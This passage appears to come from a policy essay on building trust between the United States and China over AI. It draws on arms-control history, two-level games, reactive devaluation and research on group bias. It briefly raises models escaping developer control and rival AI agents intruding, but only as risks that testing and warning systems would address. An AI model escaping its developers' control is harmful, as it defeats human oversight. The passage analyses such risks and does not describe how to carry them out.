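Better training methods could make monitoring obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. At the faster rate, it would take 28. Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that falling costs give more actors a reason to acquire a capability, and an agreement between two governments would not bind those actors.

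Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a capability out of reach forever. They would monitor the newest systems so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes training more efficient, but inspectors would then have to check what scientists are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could look for forbidden work in the training data at monitored sites. Cheats would be tempted to use those sites because they hold so much of the computing power. Efficient training is therefore a strong objection to a permanent limit, but a much weaker one to an agreement lasting a few years.

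A second objection is that a test result is weak evidence of a government's intentions. A government whose model refuses to help with cyberattacks may have another model for that purpose, or may train one next year. This is true, but many safety agreements don't depend on knowing intentions. If a test shows that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control, the rival is safer from that accident even if the developer's government is hostile. Repeated tests would also show whether the government keeps its promises, which matters more to an agreement than how the government privately feels. Tests are much less useful against a planned attack.

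The third objection is that disclosure may help the side that is behind, because inspectors could take the leading laboratory's methods home. The trailing side also takes a risk, because inspectors might discover how far behind it is, as Khrushchev feared in the 1960s. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that signaling requires openness, which can conflict with security.

Even a small leak can cancel much of the benefit of checking. Suppose that submitting to checks reveals secrets and so lowers the state's payoff by half a point, whether or not its rival cheats. Cooperation is then worth 2.5 and being exploited −0.5, and the trust threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Pass-or-fail results and trusted computers should reduce the loss. Governments could also start with information that is less useful to a competitor, such as who owns which chips. These measures work well for civilian sites, but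 none would persuade military commanders to open a military data centre.

### Measures that need little trust

Some measures are safe to try with a rival that may cheat, and others make sense only with strong checks or a good deal of trust.

| Measure | What an honest side loses if its rival cheats | Trust needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging testing methods | Very little, if it leaves out sensitive details | Little | Yes |
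| Listing large civilian data centres | Little, since the rival could find most of them anyway | Little | Yes |
| Developing checking equipment together | Some time and money | Little | Yes |
| Checking the location of civilian chips | It reveals its own stock while the rival hides some | Moderate | Partly |
| Witnessing each other's safety tests | It reveals capabilities and may get false results in return | Moderate | Only in friendly trials |
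| Limiting the training of new models | It could fall behind | High without strong checks | Not with confidence |
| Inspecting military data centres | It could expose defence secrets | High | Technically yes |

The measures at the top of the table require little sacrifice, so they are easy to accept but weak evidence of good faith. An untrustworthy government would probably exchange testing methods too. Joint work on verification equipment also requires little sacrifice, but it is more useful because the stricter measures depend on it. Engineers from both countries could design a sealed testing computer and try to break into it, using a harmless public model so that neither side risked revealing secrets.

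If governments needed a strict limit before such equipment was ready, they could use a crude method that Barnett describes. Each side would switch off its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This requires hardly any new technology, but neither country could use its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the less drastic methods still needed years of research.

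## Why governments do not change their attitudes as individuals do

Neither neighbour in the driveway dispute had to consult anyone. The woman who paid the lawyer also decided whether to keep paying him, and nobody could replace her with someone angrier. Deutsch's four conditions suit a party that feels the harm of a quarrel, weighs the other side's conduct and makes its own decisions. In a government, different people do each of these things. The signals and checks proposed for AI would change a government's policy only if they persuaded enough of these people at about the same time.

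### Costs that fall on other people

Awareness of harm has less effect when the people harmed do not make the decisions. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) drew on their work with community leaders, activists and former prisoners in Northern Ireland and in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The barriers to peace they list include leaders and elites who put their own interests ahead of those of the people they represent, and bureaucratic practices that discourage officials from taking political risks.

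After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Soviet officials who knew about the military laboratory had more to fear from exposure than from another accident. Rivalry in AI also harms some groups within a country and benefits others. American chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and the company can lobby against them but cannot repeal them. An AI laboratory profits from the rivalry, even if its country does not, when it wins subsidies or lighter regulation by pointing to a foreign competitor.

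Officials may also have personal reasons not to notice the harm. Bland and Ross think it is futile to try to convince people of something they "can't afford to understand", such as a conclusion that would humiliate them. To recognize the harm, an official who has spent ten years building a policy of confrontation would have to accept that much of this work had made the country less safe.

Voters can sometimes make a government take account of harms it would otherwise ignore, as public anxiety about nuclear fallout did before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. An AI accident that closed hospitals might have a similar effect, but one that damaged a single software company probably would not.

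### Two negotiations at once

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one level, and with legislators, agencies, companies and voters at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a leader could get approved at home. Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

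The dispute over test-ban inspections is a rough example. Suppose the American Senate would have approved any treaty with at least five inspections a year, and the Soviet leadership would have approved any treaty with at most three. No number would have satisfied both, however well the two leaders got on. The win-sets, meaning the terms each side could approve at home, overlapped only once the negotiators left out underground tests.

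A leader's own motivation to change is therefore not enough. A rival also has trouble judging that motivation, because a small win-set can help a leader in bargaining. A president who says the Senate will never accept a certain clause may get a better deal, so leaders have an incentive to exaggerate the opposition at home. A leader may also make a promise sincerely and then fail to get it approved, as when President Woodrow Wilson helped to create the League of Nations and the Senate kept the United States out of it. Putnam called such failures involuntary defection, and from abroad they can look just like bad faith.

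Winning approval at home can also reduce what the rival gains. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban, Kennedy accepted conditions that left Moscow facing a more active American weapons programme than the ban alone implied.

Leaders have to reassure two audiences that want to hear different things. Bland and Ross describe how Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin told their supporters that entering government was a shrewd way to reach the movement's old goals, while trying to convince the British government and Northern Ireland's unionists that they had fundamentally changed course. Each message would have been damaging if the wrong audience had believed it too completely. According to Bland and Ross, the republicans and their loyalist opponents reassured both audiences by taking steps that improved their own supporters' daily lives and showed the other side a future it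 could bear.

Such steps differ from the costly signals in Kydd's model because the party taking them benefits too. A hostile party might take some of them for the benefits alone, so they are weaker evidence of good faith. But a leader can keep taking them for longer, because supporters can point to a benefit from each one.

Opponents of an agreement can also wreck it. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt made few concessions when he addressed the Israeli parliament in 1977, but Israelis took the visit itself as a sign that they could make peace with him. Egyptian extremists killed him four years later. Leaders who suppress such opponents lose support at home, but tolerating them makes leaders appear insincere abroad. Bland and Ross recommend that the two sides plan together how to respond to these opponents, and that they not accuse each other of bad faith every time those efforts fall short.

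### Hawks who seek peace

Some leaders have more freedom at home to reconcile with an enemy than others. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test the old claim that only someone like Nixon could have gone to China. They found that leaders with hawkish reputations are better placed than doves to win domestic support for reconciliation. A hawk who proposes peace is acting out of character, which may reassure voters that the case for peace is strong.

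The same reputation can be a disadvantage abroad. In April and May 2021, researchers surveyed 4,575 American adults about an imaginary Russian president in 2027 who closes some military bases in the Arctic. They told half the respondents that he favoured military solutions and the other half that he favoured diplomacy. They also varied how many bases he closed. Respondents said whether the United States should reduce its own bases in the region.

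In one of the two surveys, American forces in the Arctic were stronger than Russian ones. When Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. Closing five bases instead of one raised overall support from 37% to 45%, but support was still about 12 points lower for the hawk than for the dove. The gap had been 16 points when Russia closed one base, but the decrease could easily be due to chance.

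In the other survey, Russia was stronger and had nine bases to America's seven. When it closed one, only 18% of respondents wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference. Respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace, but they didn't think this made it safe to reduce American forces while Russia remained stronger. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, which reversed the local balance, support for reciprocating rose to 44%.

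Evidence of good faith may therefore sway governments only when acting on it would not leave them weaker than their rival. If Chinese officials react as these Americans did, then as long as China remained behind, an American assurance about AI would do little to persuade them to hold back.

### When the enemy makes the proposal

An enemy's offer can seem worse simply because the enemy made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Among those told it came from Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from Gorbachev.

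*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) studied people living with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli government peace plan less when they believed that Palestinians had written it. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also thought a proposal from their own government, which was then dovish, was bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians. A third study looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them.

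The hawks' reaction suggests that domestic opponents in a two-level game may treat their own government's peace proposal much as they would treat the enemy's. A government that publishes a generous offer could lose domestic support for it while the rival also discounts it.

*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that this discounting can be reasonable. If a proposal's effects are uncertain, an opponent's support for it is evidence that it helps the opponent. An American official who receives a Chinese plan for testing AI models should ask why China wants it, but would be wrong to assume that whatever helps China must harm the United States. Both countries could gain from a warning system for escaped AI agents, and in that case China's enthusiasm would not be a bad sign.

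*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* found that Israeli Jews rated a proposed Israeli concession more favourably when a news report said that the Palestinians had rejected it. A government that publicly welcomes a rival's concession may therefore make it harder for the rival to defend at home, so a government that wants the agreement may have to sound disappointed with it.

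Reactive devaluation thus makes a rival's proposal seem both less beneficial and weaker evidence of good faith. Since 80% of the pedestrians responded favorably when the proposal was attributed to unnamed analysts, governments may do better with a draft from neutral experts, or from a group with members from both sides, than with one that either government presents as its own.

### Groups in conflict games

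Cabinets and committees make most foreign policy, and groups often behave differently from their members. A typical experiment compares two people playing a prisoner's dilemma with two groups playing the same game. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues combined 130 such comparisons, from games and similar situations, and found that groups generally competed more with each other than individuals did. A later paper, *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, still treats the difference as a robust finding.

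Groups tend to compete more than individuals do, which Wildschut and colleagues attribute to greater fear and greed between groups. In the trust model, a fearful group assigns a lower probability, p, to the other side's cooperation, and a greedy one puts a higher value, T, on exploiting that cooperation. Two delegations might therefore fail to agree even if any two of their members could have agreed as individuals.

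*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports that being answerable to the group widens the gap between how individuals treat each other and how groups do. Accountability does this by enforcing parochialism, which means favouring one's own group regardless of the effect on outsiders. Diplomats have to account to their governments for whatever they concede, so they work under this pressure all the time.

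Foreign policy groups also have to interpret ambiguous events, and discussion might correct their members' individual errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) tested this in three large experiments. They covered three biases that can make conflict more likely: reactive devaluation, the intentionality bias (assuming that someone who caused harm meant to), and the tendency to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

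Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Groups with a hierarchy did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea that groups prevent bad decisions (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). Kertzer thought the findings meant that group deliberation would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after his invasion of Ukraine went badly.

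These experiments give good reason to keep using psychology to study governments. Individual biases seem to survive in meetings, so a model of one person's hostility should still predict some of what a government does. The intentionality bias is particularly relevant to AI, because a council that learns of an intrusion by a rival's AI agents would probably suspect an attack as quickly as any of its members would alone.

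The two sets of results are compatible. Wildschut and colleagues compared how competitively individuals and groups behave towards an opponent, while Kertzer and colleagues compared the judgments that individuals and groups reach about foreign policy scenarios. A group could judge an event no more harshly than its members would individually and still bargain harder over it.

### Students, voters and ministers

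None of these experiments studied governments. The games mostly involve people from individualistic countries such as the United States and the Netherlands, often students, playing for small stakes. The difference between individuals and groups also appears in Japan and outside the laboratory, so it is less likely to be peculiar to American students. But governments have armies, intelligence agencies and histories with their opponents, which student groups do not.

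Surveys of the public are more directly useful for studying domestic pressure, because voters are one of the audiences a leader has to satisfy, than for learning what leaders themselves would think. However, Kertzer reviewed earlier experiments and found that elites and ordinary citizens usually respond to experimental changes in much the same way. An indirect check in the Arctic surveys looked at respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics, and the conclusions did not change.

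Even a person who resembles a minister differs from a real one, who sees intelligence reports, may have known the foreign leader for years, and has months to reconsider. A minister may also know the saying that only Nixon could go to China, and so make allowances when a foreign leader is a hawk. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017) argues that experience can have both good and bad psychological effects on a group that decides about war, depending on how it is divided between leaders and advisers.

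The experiments are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. They give good reason to expect officials to discount a rival's proposals, but not to expect a drop from 90% to 44%. None of the experiments described here studied Chinese officials, and a finding about American voters is a weak guide to a leadership that does not face competitive elections.

### Agencies that contradict each other

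A government has a harder time showing good faith than a person does, because its parts do not always act together. On 27 October 1962, while Kennedy was trying to calm the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 plane collecting air samples in the Arctic strayed over Soviet territory. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

Agencies also have their own responsibilities and interests. A trade ministry may want to sell the rival a chip that a defence ministry wants to withhold. A foreign government then has to decide which ministry represents the state. Beijing would have faced this problem over the chip rule of November 2026 if the Treasury had not helped to write it.

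A careful observer should allow for this by treating a missing concession as much weaker evidence of hostility when the rival government is divided than when it is united. In the earlier example, 90% of trustworthy governments and 30% of untrustworthy ones made a concession. Seeing one raised belief in the rival's trustworthiness from 0.6 to 0.82, and not seeing one lowered it to 0.18. If agencies block a third of all concessions, whatever the leader wants, the rates fall to 60% and 20%. A concession that gets through still raises belief to 0.82, but a missing one lowers it only to 0.43.

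Sometimes the agency that remains hostile controls the army. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and they signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. By May, India had discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. How much Sharif knew about the operation is still disputed. If he knew little, Vajpayee may have been right about Sharif but wrong about what Pakistan would do.

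### Successors

A person who comes to trust a neighbour will still trust them next year, but a government may by then have a new leader who doesn't share its earlier trust in a rival. Trump's team, for example, had no obligation to maintain the working relationships of the officials who had met in Geneva under Biden.

Even excellent evidence about a rival's present leader is less valuable if a successor might take over. The leader might be 90% likely to keep an agreement but have only a 60% chance of staying in office while it lasts. If a successor would be 40% likely to keep it, the overall probability of cooperation is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example. If the agreement were hard enough to abandon that a successor would be 70% likely to keep it, the total would rise to 0.82. Ratification, joint staff and equipment that both sides have paid for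 can all make an agreement harder to abandon, though the INF Treaty had ratification and inspections and still ended.

The problem differs between Washington and Beijing. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and any agreement that runs past then will depend on a successor whom Chinese officials cannot yet identify. Xi's leadership has no fixed end, so Americans know better whom they will be dealing with, but they would know less about what to expect if he left suddenly.

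Turnover can also end hostility, because a government, unlike an individual, can replace a decision-maker who would never have admitted a mistake. Gorbachev could criticise Soviet policy more freely than his predecessors because he had not made most of it.

### Rivalry without hostile feeling

States can also arm, race and fight without the hostility that Deutsch wanted to reduce. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. States are safest when defending is easier and the weapons can be told apart, because they then have less to fear from each other's preparations. A peaceful state can also show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, or by withdrawing offensive ones, as Gorbachev did.

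AI does badly on the second test. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers. It is unclear whether attack or defence will benefit more overall. Two governments that do not want to harm each other could therefore both build such models as fast as possible, because neither could rule out that the other was planning an attack.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war, but one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

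In a simple example, two states share something worth 10 units a year for the next ten years. If they fight now, each can expect to get half the total, or 50 units, minus 15 for the damage, which leaves 35. But one state is growing stronger, and from next year it will be able to hold the other to 1 unit a year. If the declining state waits, it gets at most 19 units, 10 this year and 1 in each of the next nine. Both would do better than by fighting if they permanently split the yearly 10 units, with 4 going to the declining state and 6 to the rising one, for totals of 40 and 60. The rising state can sincerely promise this today, but the declining state fights because nobody can make its rival keep the promise once it is strong.

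With AI, the declining state might race instead. A government that expects its rival's models to bring lasting dominance has a reason to hurry even if it trusts the rival's present leaders. Patell and Guest examined how a dominant United States could reassure its adversaries, which is a problem with the same structure. Better evidence of today's intentions would not solve it, because the doubt is about what a government will later want and be able to take.

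Bland and Ross noticed a related weakness in ceasefires and other interim agreements. Each party may accept one because it expects events to favour it, and the party that is wrong then has little reason to continue. They also found that the stronger side usually wants permanent terms, while the weaker side wants to be able to renegotiate when its position improves. A limit on AI development could face both problems, because American officials expect to keep their lead and Chinese officials hope to end it.

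Commitment problems mainly affect what a government expects to gain from an agreement. It has to expect the benefit to last after the balance of power changes. Slower shifts in power, deposits that a government loses if it cheats, and reliable checks can all make a lasting benefit more likely, however the two governments feel about each other.

### Meetings between leaders

The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues that leaders who meet face to face can judge each other's sincerity in a way that written messages don't allow, because people pick up small cues from each other's expressions and movements, partly without meaning to. Nicholas Wheeler, whose account of Gorbachev emphasises personal trust, agrees and adds that a bond formed in person can lead each leader to interpret the other's ambiguous actions more generously.

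Their case is stronger than sceptics of summits often allow. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely on personal impressions, and Reagan's view began to change before the largest Soviet concessions. Personal contact should also matter more where a few people control policy. Trump and Xi both personally control foreign policy to an unusual degree, and their repeated meetings in 2026 gave each of them far more direct experience of the other than the rest of their governments had. Holmes also helped to run the experiments on hawkish biases, so he has not ignored how groups decide.

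Leaders feel confident in their impressions whether or not they are right. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on once he had given his word. A practised deceiver can control the signs that other people look for. Even a leader who judges a counterpart correctly learns nothing from this about that person's generals or successor.

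Meetings therefore give a leader good evidence for deciding whether to keep talking, but they are a poor basis for a concession that would be dangerous if the other leader lost an election or an argument with the army.

### Kelman's workshops and the journey home

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman tried to use personal contact without waiting for leaders. He developed his method, interactive problem solving, from the work of John Burton and applied it for more than three decades, mainly to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A workshop typically brought a handful of influential Israelis and Palestinians together for a few days in a university setting. They included politicians, journalists and scholars, but usually not serving officials. The discussions were confidential, and nobody had to defend a government's position.

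The facilitators asked each side to explain its needs and fears until the other understood them. Then the participants looked together for solutions that would satisfy both sides and discussed the political obstacles to carrying them out. Kelman wanted to change the participants' views and, through them, the debate in their own societies. Some participants later became negotiators or advisers.

Participants who had come to see the enemy's fears as real faced their main difficulty when they returned home, to colleagues who had spent those days reading the usual hostile newspapers. Those colleagues might stop listening to someone whose views had visibly changed. Kelman recognised that a coalition between people on opposing sides had to remain uneasy, because members who grew too close could lose credibility at home. Choosing participants involves a similar compromise, because people outside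 government can change their minds more freely but have less influence over policy.

Bland and Ross saw something similar in dialogue groups of influential citizens. Participants who tried to write detailed peace plans often reached the same deadlock as their leaders. They made more progress when they described what they had lost in the conflict and which hopes they had given up. These accounts convinced each side that the other was making real sacrifices too.

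The activists they worked with also preferred plans that made these sacrifices plain. The Geneva Accord, an unofficial plan for Israel and the Palestinians, was almost 10,000 words long and gave refugees five options, several of them subject to other parties' discretion. In a rival plan of 465 words, Sari Nusseibeh and Ami Ayalon stated outright what each people would give up. Nearly all the activists welcomed its clarity, although some still supported the longer accord. Neither plan made much progress with governments, whose leaders were politically weak at the time.

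AI scientists who join unofficial dialogues face a milder version of this problem. They seldom have to overcome decades of violence, but they may still make colleagues at home suspicious. This could happen to a Chinese scientist who endorses limits that the US government also favours, or an American who recommends sharing test methods with China. A joint statement helps them show that others agreed, but it will have no effect unless someone explains it to an official who did not attend the talks and has no reason to be grateful for it.

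### The four conditions in terms of a government

Each condition describes a state of mind in a person, but for a government it has to describe which people are persuaded, what power they have, and whether the result is likely to last.

| Condition | Form that fits a government | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Leaders want a less hostile policy, and the groups able to block it support it or can be induced to accept it | Votes, budgets, and who has been able to stop earlier agreements |
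| Awareness of costs | Officials with authority over policy see that rivalry itself causes harm, and the harm reaches them or people they must answer to | Internal assessments from before the talks, and public pressure |
| Evidence of good faith | The rival's agencies, as well as its leader, act in ways that a hostile state would avoid, and a successor would find it costly to reverse course | Conduct across several agencies and, where possible, more than one leader |
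| Perceived gains | Enough influential groups expect to do better under an agreement, and to go on doing better if the balance of power shifts | Who benefits, who loses, and what happens if one side gets ahead |

A government can meet these conditions without most of its officials changing their minds. Bland and Ross observed that a militant may turn to politics without a great change of conviction, when the case for violence falls from 51% to 49%. Similarly, a government's policy can change when the few officials with the deciding say shift their views that slightly, or when one of them is replaced, even if the other officials remain as suspicious as before.
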